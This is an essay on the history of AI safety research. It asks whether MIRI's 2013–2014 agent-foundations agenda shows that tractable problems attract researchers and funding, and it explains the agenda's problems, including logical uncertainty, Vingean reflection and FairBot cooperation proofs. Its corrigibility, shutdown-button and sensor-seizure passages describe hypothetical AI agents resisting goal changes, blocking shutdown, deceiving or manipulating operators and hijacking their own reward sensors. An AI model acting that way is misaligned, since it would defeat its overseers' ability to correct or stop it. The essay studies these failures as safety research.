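# MIRI's 2013–2014 Research Agenda as a Test of Whether Tractable Problems Draw Researchers and Funding

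## What is the tractability thesis, and how can one agenda test it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, worked on the subject when very few others did. In December 2014 it published a research agenda, a set of open mathematical problems that it called tractable and considered relevant to controlling machines more intelligent than people. Few researchers in machine learning, then the fastest-advancing branch of AI, took up these problems, but AI safety still became a funded field within a few years.

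One explanation for the field's late start is that it lacked problems people could work on. MIRI's agenda can test that explanation because it gave such problems, on a known date, to people who had not been working on them.

### Warnings before there was a field

The worry is about as old as the computer. A timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 statement that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Turing may not have been entirely serious. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he joked that the pig or the rat might equally supersede us, and that people could always turn off the power at strategic moments.

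In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described checkers programs that reviewed their past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener warned more generally that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

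The statistician I. J. Good went further in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines and would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it stayed docile. By 1970 he was calling for an association to study the matter and hoping for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also explained that a power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend who should operate the switch and later replace those operators with robots.

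In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss these issues. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group listed loss of control over systems too complex to understand among the risks, and suggested that research on programs that understand other programs might help. But its members signed a conclusion that committed nobody to anything, reasoning that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, tried to reconvene them in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find the money or the participants.

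Perhaps no field followed Wiener's warning because a scientist who agreed with him in 1960 had no theorem to prove and no experiment to run. The *tractability thesis* generalises this explanation. It holds that concern about dangerous AI drew few researchers until there were problems on which they could make progress. The stronger *machine-learning version of the thesis* holds that those problems could draw people and money only if they were stated in terms machine-learning researchers already used.

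Chris Olah came close to the stronger claim in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and thought it essential to ground concerns in real machine-learning research. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a personal blog post, makes a similar plea but sets superintelligence aside. Both posts give advice about how to do the work rather than make a historical claim about why people had stayed away.

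Historians and researchers have given other reasons. Powell thinks the 1972 signatories were being disingenuous when they said it was too soon to act, which weakens their conclusion's apparent support for the tractability thesis. Michie knew that a government review was about to move British funding away from his kind of research, and John McCarthy, another participant, expected AI itself to help people choose better policies. An online forum question, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, suggests, among other explanations, that the pioneers privately knew powerful AI was a long way off, in which case working on even a solvable problem might have seemed a waste of a career.

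Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer four reasons for the shortage of technical writing on extinction risk from AI:

- The problem involves so many stakeholders that a single researcher can hardly pursue it.
- Computer scientists had no custom of assessing possible harms in print.
- Most relevant work also serves smaller-scale safety problems, so authors explain it by those.
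- The topic's origins in science fiction put academics off.

Critch and Krueger's list does not include a lack of solvable problems. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because they were explaining why authors seldom mention extinction, a narrower question than why so few people worked on preventing it. Their point about smaller-scale safety also implies that some of this work existed under other names.

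### MIRI and machine learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build safe advanced AI. It later stopped trying to build advanced AI and began to focus on its dangers. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 and became a major funder of AI safety, MIRI's staff spent several years mostly writing for the public, seeking to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and made technical research its main activity, though *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the renaming to 2012. MIRI stood outside mainstream academia throughout, and its research often fitted no academic subfield.

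Machine learning is a way of building AI through training instead of hand-written rules. Programmers choose a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. A training procedure then goes through examples and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for instance by playing a video game, and training adjusts the numbers to favour behaviour that earned more reward. The checkers programs Wiener discussed were precursors of both.

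A neural network is a model loosely inspired by the brain and built from layers of simple units. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale them up. Strong results followed in image recognition, then in Atari games and the board game Go. Researchers in the field mostly settle disputes by experiment. They train a system, score it on a shared test, and compare the score with earlier ones.

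MIRI's agenda appeared two years after deep learning's breakthrough, so it is "pre-deep-learning" only in its content. Its problems concern how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and accept correction, without assuming that the agent is a trained neural network. Timing alone cannot explain that choice, although in 2014 it was far from settled that deep learning would lead to the most capable systems.

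### Three meanings of "tractable"

People who call a problem tractable may mean different things. They may mean that it is *workable*, so that someone with the right training can make progress on it now. They may mean that it is *recognised* by an existing research community as its own, so that supervisors assign it, reviewers can judge a solution, and a good result helps a career. Funders often mean that it is *cost-effective*, so that an extra dollar or researcher produces a lot of progress.

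A problem can be tractable in one sense but not in another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a software company wants a program that inspects other programs for faults, including new versions of itself. A logician designs a toy programming language with a handful of instructions and proves, after a year, that an inspector written in it can approve its own successors without ever approving a faulty one. The problem was plainly workable. A doctoral student in machine learning reads the proof, but she finds no data to train on and no earlier score to beat, and the conference where she needs to publish has few reviewers who could check the argument. Her supervisor suggests another topic. Logicians find the proof sound but rather routine, so neither group wants to take up the problem.

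The company could put its question in *machine-learning form*, as a problem about systems that learn from data or reward. Researchers could then use the field's own models and experiments and publish in its venues. For example, the company might train a network to flag faulty code and measure how much worse the network does on code it wrote itself. The student could start right away, but she would get an error rate rather than the guarantee the logician had, and it is debatable whether she would still be working on the company's problem.

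Recognition can also depend on who is speaking. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, recalls that the machine-learning researchers in his circle dismissed Russell as a representative of the older AI that machine learning had displaced.

Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, showed what the funder meant by tractability in a 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and said tractability had long been his biggest reservation about AI risk, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he had come to see at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years,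 on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that substantial work was worth doing immediately.

In the same essay, Karnofsky observed that the fields of AI and machine learning gave their members little incentive to engage with such questions. On his account, then, workable problems existed that no established field recognised. When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out that June, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it, in a post of the same title, to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the cause was. This suggests that presenting the problems as machine-learning problems helped persuade at least one funder, or helped him persuade others. The evidence is weak because four of the paper's authors were friends and advisers of his foundation, and he had announced AI risk as a major priority before the paper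 appeared.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides the thesis and its machine-learning version, three rival explanations are worth considering, and each predicts something different about MIRI's agenda. "Uptake" here means use of the research by people outside MIRI, as seen in papers, citations, hires and grants.

| Explanation | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
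| Tractability thesis, in its simple form | Outsiders begin to work on the problems once MIRI has stated them, even though the problems are mathematical | Real progress on the problems, yet little uptake |
| Machine-learning version | Some logicians or philosophers may join; machine-learning researchers and large funders come only for problems in machine-learning form | Restated problems that fare no better, or money that arrives before any restatement |
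| The problems were not really tractable | MIRI's own staff get stuck, or produce results that experts consider slight | Results that outside experts consider substantial |
| The problems were tractable but judged irrelevant | Experts accept the proofs and decline to join, because they doubt that the proofs would make real systems safer | Experts who grant the relevance and still stay away |
| Money, prestige and visible AI progress drew people, whatever the problems | Growth follows grants, famous names and impressive systems; the content of an agenda makes little difference | Two agendas with similar backing and timing, and very different uptake |

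Low uptake settles very little, because it is expected under every explanation except the simple thesis. It doesn't necessarily refute even the simple thesis, which, as defined above, is that a field without workable problems will have few researchers. People easily confuse this with the claim that stating workable problems is enough to attract researchers. If MIRI's problems were workable and hardly anyone came, the second claim is wrong, but the first could still be true. Evidence against the first would be researchers and money arriving in quantity *before* there was anything workable for them to do, so the order of events matters as much as the number of citations.

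Expert opinion helps most when the experts answer separate questions. Open Philanthropy asked how much progress MIRI had made and how relevant its agenda was to reducing the risk. A poor rating for progress would suggest that the problems were not really tractable. Researchers may also have had reason to ignore the problems, which a poor rating for relevance would suggest.

The machine-learning version and the charge of irrelevance are harder to tell apart, because both imply that machine-learning researchers will ignore a theorem about ideal agents but work on an experiment with a neural network. Under the machine-learning version, they ignore the theorem because they lack familiar terms, methods and rewards. Under the charge of irrelevance, they do so because they lack a reason to believe it would ever apply. Restating a problem in machine-learning form usually changes both conditions,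 since the new problem is easier to publish on and closer to the systems people are building. The researchers' stated reasons help somewhat, though people do not always know, or say, why they passed over a topic.

Deep learning similarly complicates the explanation based on money and prestige. Burden and colleagues write that the deep learning revolution and the attention given to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped rally talent and funding. They add that deep learning gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, which encouraged experimental work on safety. Deep learning may therefore have both drawn people to the field and given them research to do there.

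A single agenda can refute the claim that tractable problems always draw researchers and funding, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed to the outcome. This agenda also came from an unusual source. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being associated with it. The same problems might have fared better coming from a well-known university department.

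Two comparisons reduce the uncertainty. In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda based on machine learning, so the form of the problems changed while the organisation stayed the same. *Concrete Problems* appeared weeks later from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so both the form of the problems and the people presenting them changed. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because other conditions had changed too. By August 2015, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants in the area, about ten times MIRI's annual budget.

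## What did MIRI expect from mathematics, and which problems did it set?

In early 2013 MIRI's leaders decided to spend less time warning about the dangers of AI and more time on mathematics. They expected a clearly stated mathematical problem to interest capable people, including those who cared little about these dangers. This was a version of the tractability thesis, and MIRI acted on it for nearly two years before publishing its agenda.

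### Muehlhauser's case for mathematics

Until then MIRI had divided its effort among research, training in rational thinking and the Singularity Summit. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training, and Singularity University took over the Summit. After three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would cut back public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI with humane values. Research groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, had begun similar outreach.

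Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, sorted the open questions about Friendly AI into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. Philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state precisely. He hoped they would all eventually become mathematics problems, as had happened when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised rational choice and Claude Shannon formalised information.

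In November, Muehlhauser extended the argument in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers had wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed that mathematical models called probabilistic graphical models sometimes let people infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser thought research on Friendly AI could follow the same path, but he added that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. Someone could therefore solve the mathematical problem completely without answering the philosophical question it came from.

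His other reasons concerned who would do the work. Research on strategy, such as forecasting how AI would develop, was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it. It also got little attention from academics because it crossed disciplines and rested on speculative assumptions that many of them rejected. By contrast, any mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and might work on it even without thinking it socially important. In October 2013 Muehlhauser added that technical work attracted more capable thinkers, some of whom he was already inviting to a reading group on strategy.

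As evidence of academic interest, he reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its appearing online. MIRI repeated the story in its newsletter that spring and described a party where a visiting researcher from Berkeley explained one of the open problems to about 50 guests. Gowers's comment showed that a leading mathematician could follow the work, but commenting on a draft takes far less effort than changing one's research. MIRI was fairly cautious about the bet, planning small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to learn what produced results before it hired many researchers.

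### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript of the discussion.

Yudkowsky planned to find researchers who could map the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and then pay them to work on those problems. His plan relied very little on persuading other people. He had never had much hope of approaching a careless AI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. He said the community he was gathering was more for doing research than for influencing anyone else.

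MIRI had also considered machine learning. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other specialised programs. He compared MIRI's approach to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a different design from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add safety to a quickly built system after it was finished.

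Steinhardt listed three disagreements. He did not think AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He thought the goal of attracting the most intelligent people was too simple, since people have different skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for this work. He was also less convinced that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it.

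Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it needed a large, decentralised academic field, comparable to string theory, so MIRI should spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field and convince them that the danger was real. Yudkowsky could not see how a whole field would learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unfriendly one years earlier. The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, because engaging academics was already a large part of his job. He suspected they disagreed mainly about which academics to approach.

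They also disagreed about how to present a problem. Amodei thought MIRI only had to explain in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, and academics would formalise it themselves. Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to sharpen a problem until it was 50% or 80% solved before anyone else would take it on. MIRI's (2014) list of disagreements, published with the transcript, puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side. But in the conversation, Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's method to get more engagement from academics, because it gave them an easy paper to write.

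Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sharpened problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in getting one logical reasoner to trust another. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on it because any advanced AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky replied that it might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on, and such problems were extremely hard to find. MIRI had chosen the problem partly because it was tractable, but Steinhardt, an informed outsider, thought MIRI had chosen it because it was important. Any outsider who made the same mistake and doubted that the problem was important would have had a good reason to ignore the work.

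Near the end Yudkowsky posed another problem to Steinhardt, which was to design a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a 1 from a certain input, and thought that specialists in program verification had surely solved something similar. Yudkowsky said this missed the difficulty. He wanted an agent that pursues a goal, such as building the highest possible stack of red blocks, and still does not put its hand between the operator and the button. After a long exchange Steinhardt said he understood the problem, but he thought its hard version depended on several others that researchers should solve first. He was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that it did not know at the start.

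Steinhardt was a machine-learning researcher who was very receptive to MIRI, but he still preferred a different problem. According to MIRI's (2014) paraphrased notes of a further conversation, he told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that cultural and communication differences were probably a bigger barrier for MIRI than the length of its arguments. He would have started from badly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones, and asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people were not excited by the framing.

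### How the predictions turned out

The participants made several predictions that can now be checked, though they seldom gave dates or probabilities. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost out. Steinhardt correctly replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky made an exception for newer networks, whose inner workings he thought were easier to examine. Both men agreed that researchers had come to prefer methods they could understand. They were wrong, since the most successful systems of the next decade were large networks that even their builders struggled to interpret.

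Steinhardt also expected researchers to look for ways to give systems goals that were too complicated to write by hand. He pointed to existing programs that inferred from a person's driving which kinds of road they preferred. He knew of nobody working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Within ten years, companies were training their main products on human judgements of good and bad answers. Yudkowsky's version of the problem arguably remained open, because he wanted a rule for deriving goals that would keep working as the AI rewrote itself.

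Steinhardt and Amodei thought it fairly plausible that people would build a machine that simply answered questions in English. Yudkowsky guessed that a powerful system of this kind with no goals of its own would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. Chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject arrived within a decade, although it is debatable whether they have goals of their own.

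Yudkowsky thought AI was beyond governments, and that a warning like the one Einstein sent to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons would no longer work. Karnofsky strongly disagreed. In 2023 the British government held an international summit on the risks of advanced AI and set up an institute to test models, which shows that it was paying attention to the risks, though not necessarily that it understood them.

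On the whole, the critics predicted other people's behavior better than Yudkowsky did. His most important forecasts were about how superintelligent systems would behave, and nobody can check those yet. But his pessimism about other people had shaped the plan, because there is little point in translating problems for researchers who will never want to work on them. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, tried the opposite approach.

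### The agenda and the argument from chess

MIRI set out its problems in full in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. By "agent" they meant any system that chooses actions to reach goals. They called a superhuman system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Their agenda contains 14 technical problems and one philosophical one. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, listed six supporting papers. Eight of the technical problems concern highly reliable agent design, the part of the agenda least like machine learning.

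Solving these eight problems requires a theory of good reasoning and decision-making, but not a program that anyone could run. Some of the problems concern reasoners with limited powers of deduction, but even there the aim is to work out what such a reasoner should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein justified this emphasis on theory with the history of computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can calculate because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position.

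In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly, given enough time. It would build a tree of every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. The machine would mark each final position as a win, loss or draw and work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best option, until it knew the value of every move available now. No computer can finish this calculation for chess, so a practical program searches only part of the tree and estimates the value of the positions where it stops. Shannon's ideal defines the values that the program is trying to estimate. Without it, a programmer would find it hard to say why a rule of thumb should work.

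Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They accepted that practice has come before theory in many fields, but argued that theory should come first where mistakes can be fatal, because testing cannot cover the situations a superhuman system might create. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary program meant to design an oscillator turned circuit-board tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the parts its designers considered relevant would not have produced this result.

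The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the rules of chess already defined a win and Shannon only had to describe how to search for one. There was no comparable definition of what it means for an agent to do well in the real world, and much of the agenda is an attempt to supply one.

### World-models

One existing ideal is the predictor Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It receives a stream of bits (0s and 1s) from its environment and predicts the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the stream. Shorter programs start with more weight. The starting weight of an *n*-bit program is proportional to 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. The predictor discards each program whose output doesn't match the stream and bases its forecast on the rest.

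Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world it predicts. A real agent is part of the world, runs on hardware that the world can damage, and can change what it is trying to predict. The predictor cannot represent a world that contains itself, because its only candidate worlds are computer programs, and no computer program can carry out its full calculation. The problem of *naturalized induction* is to find the equivalent of Solomonoff's ideal for an agent inside its environment. A solution would have to define which possible worlds contain the agent, which of those worlds count as simpler, and how to score the agent's performance.

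How to score an agent is a separate problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had extended Solomonoff's idea to agents that act, and rated each agent by the reward it receives through its observations. An agent could score well on this measure by seizing control of its own sensors. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a score based on what happens in the world, which requires a way to find the things people care about in the agent's model of the world.

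MIRI gave the example of an agent meant to maximise the amount of diamond. Its programmers define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but the agent's model of the world may be a long program with no part labelled "atom", or it may describe quantum fields instead of atoms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of locating the objects named in a goal within a world-model that describes reality in different terms. The formal problem also includes determining which kinds of world-model make this possible.

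### Decisions and logical uncertainty

A simple way to make decisions is to imagine taking each available action, work out what would follow, and choose the one with the best outcome. But if the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of those actions. To evaluate the others, it must reason about a world in which its program produces an output that it does not actually produce.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so standard causal reasoning recommends it. But if the players are identical copies of one program, they must make the same choice. Each then gets 2 points if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, so they do better to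 cooperate. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed while varying its own is considering outcomes that cannot happen.

The answer may look obvious for exact copies, but the agenda also includes a player that runs the same method in another programming language, and one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. The problem of *logical counterfactuals* is to work out what would follow, for every other program, if a given program chose differently than it does. Solving it would be a step towards a general procedure for identifying an agent's best action. Soares and Fallenstein did not think an AI needed such a theory to be powerful. They worried that flawed methods would be good enough to produce a superhuman system, which would then make systematic mistakes.

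*Logical uncertainty* arises because ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. The agenda illustrates this with a box containing a chain-reaction machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. In standard theory, someone who knows exactly how the machine is built should also know which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner may know the full design but not have time to work out the result. An AI has the same problem when it considers what a known program will do before running it.

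One of the two formal questions in this topic is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can assign sensible probabilities to logical statements. The standard ideal is to spread probability over complete and consistent sets of answers to every question in a formal language. Finding all the inconsistencies would require unlimited deduction, so a limited reasoner could keep each set until it finds a contradiction in it.

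The other question is which probabilities the reasoner should start from. Arithmetic makes this harder, because its usual axioms leave some statements undecided, and the starting probabilities must cover the different ways of settling them. Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive set in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computation could approximate it. MIRI conceded that researchers did not yet know which properties to require of the starting probabilities, or which were possible.

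### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that improves itself, or builds a better AI, has to judge an agent more intelligent than itself. It cannot work out everything the successor would do, since it would then already be as capable as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor without predicting each of its actions. Soares and Fallenstein named this problem *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own.

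MIRI proposed to study the problem first in formal logic, much as engineers use formal proofs when software has to be extremely reliable. This approach runs into the Löbian obstacle almost immediately. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future proofs one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

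If both agents use the same formal system, *T*, then *T* would have to prove, for every statement *P*, that "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out, because a consistent system can prove that sentence only for the statements *P* that it can already prove. Taking *P* to be a falsehood such as 0 = 1 gives Kurt Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The agent can fully trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor could trust only one that reasons in a still weaker system, and so on with each generation. The formal question is how an agent can become highly confident in others that reason as it does without running into such paradoxes.

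Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that this problem arises only in formal logic, whereas a real AI would reason with probabilities. They replied that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early probabilistic versions of logic. This was a stronger claim for the problem's relevance than Yudkowsky had made a year earlier.

### Correction and values

*Corrigibility* concerns an agent whose designers have made a mistake. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal, because a changed agent would no longer pursue it. In the agenda, MIRI asks what kind of reasoning would lead an agent to treat itself as incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways. Penalizing the agent for deceiving its operators would not be enough, because it would have a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover.

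The agenda turned Yudkowsky's button into a toy version of the problem. The task is to specify preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. A related problem is how to switch an agent's preferences on demand without giving it a stake in whether the switch happens, and another is how to make an agent want to have little effect on the world.

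*Value learning* starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. A superhuman system told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap people for experiments. Making the system smart enough to know that nobody intended this would not help, because understanding an intention does not create a desire to follow it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable but use contraception anyway.

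They therefore proposed that the system learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats in photographs, and identified three technical problems:

- The system needs a model of the world with several levels of description, built from its sensory data, so that it can connect the examples to the right objects.
- It needs to notice what the examples leave open and ask its operators. If every good example shows a happy person, it might conclude that people value smiling mechanical dolls.
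- It needs a model of its operators from which it can extract their preferences, and which can become more accurate without limit. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, was a start.

The agenda's one philosophical problem also belongs here. It asks how to act when one is uncertain about what is right.

The value-learning part of the agenda was already framed much like a machine-learning problem. It discussed training data and generalisation, built on a published technique, and overlapped with the problem that had interested Steinhardt in 2013. A machine-learning researcher who wanted to contribute could have started there, but it came last and was shorter than the part on highly reliable agent design.

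### How MIRI chose the problems

Soares and Fallenstein gave four criteria for including a topic:

- It had to be *tractable*, which they defined as containing concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately.
- It had to be *uncrowded*. There should not already be an abundance of research on it, and ordinary AI research should not be likely to solve it anyway.
- It had to be *focused* on tools for designing aligned systems in particular, as opposed to intelligent systems in general.
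- It had to be something people could not safely *delegate* to machines. An agent with reasons to deceive its makers cannot be trusted to design a corrigible one. An AI would have its own reasons to improve computer vision, so that work could wait.

The authors used "tractable" to mean workable. They also wanted uncrowded topics, which pushed MIRI away from problems that established fields recognised. They considered program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, absolutely crucial to highly reliable programs. They left it out mainly because an active community was already studying it.

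This was a sensible use of a small institute's money, since one more researcher usually adds most where there are few, but it was a poor way to attract established researchers. Including program verification would have given researchers in that field a reason to read the rest of the list. Low uptake in established fields is therefore partly a result of how MIRI selected its problems, and not all of it should be treated as evidence about tractable problems in general.

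In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later revision of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compared their problems with their own criteria. They found the topics "certainly not very crowded" and open to progress in the near future, though perhaps not to complete solutions. They were more defensive about focus, because some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory. They granted that progress on these topics might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind, but expected it to help much more with aligned ones.

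### Can a theory of safety come before the systems?

Karnofsky had already raised the most basic objection in October 2013. He agreed that making AI safe was extremely hard, and for that reason he wanted to wait for better tools. He said the right laboratory was one where researchers could experiment with an actual AI.

When the agenda came out, a reader made a similar point in the online discussion, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and said from experience that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but no prototype of a generally intelligent system existed, one might not arrive for some time, and he thought it imprudent to neglect safety until then. He argued that Shannon's ideal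 player had been real progress over Poe, even though it was not a practical program.

Another reader answered that bridges and aircraft had needed experiments alongside theory. The human mind was a stronger counterexample, since it is generally intelligent but contains no solution to naturalized induction or logical counterfactuals. Soares accepted that people might produce intelligence by combining many rules of thumb, as evolution had, but he expected a system made that way to be much harder to align. He also thought practical safety work on existing AI systems did not have a high chance of mattering later, because those systems were too far from general intelligence.

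In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein offered a more modest defence. They admitted that their work, like any early preparation, might prove irrelevant, but thought it wiser to begin than to try to produce all the relevant theory at the last minute. This is a good reason for somebody to work on the theory, but a weaker reason for a machine-learning researcher to choose it over experiments on existing systems. Soares's low opinion of such experiments also became harder to defend as those systems improved.

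In July 2016 MIRI said the 2014 agenda would appear in a Springer anthology under a new title, "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from the institute's machine-learning agenda, "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

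## How much progress did the formal work make?

MIRI got its first results quickly. A three-week workshop in April 2013 brought together 12 people, only five of whom stayed throughout, to try as many open problems as they could and learn which were most tractable. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, they made the most progress on how programs can cooperate after reading each other's code, how an agent can trust its successors, and how to define truth using probabilities. All three bear on problems in the December 2014 agenda, so MIRI had evidence that some of its problems were workable before it called them tractable. The largest later result, on logical uncertainty, came in 2016.

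### Cooperation by proof

The prisoner's dilemma changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of them. But if somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, both programs defect.

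*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of code with a proof about behaviour. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to be in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs and proofs encoded as numbers.

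It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each needs a proof about a program that needs a proof about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft that they cooperate, and his argument rests on Löb's theorem. Write □*φ* for the statement "PA has a proof of *φ*". The theorem is:

If PA proves □*φ* → *φ*, then PA proves *φ*.

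The proof uses a sentence *L* that means "if PA proves *L*, then *φ*". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose PA proved *L*. It could then prove that *L* is provable, and from those two facts derive *φ*. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if *L* is provable, *φ* is provable too. By assumption, PA also proves that if *φ* is provable, *φ* is true. Together these give "if *L* is provable, then *φ*", which is *L*. So PA proves *L*, and therefore *φ*.

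For the two FairBots, let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, and PA can verify this from the code. So PA proves □*B* → *A*, and likewise □*A* → *B*.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" has a proof of each half. PA therefore proves that if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are both true.
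3. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as *φ*. So PA proves "*A* and *B*".
4. Since a proof exists, both programs find one and cooperate.

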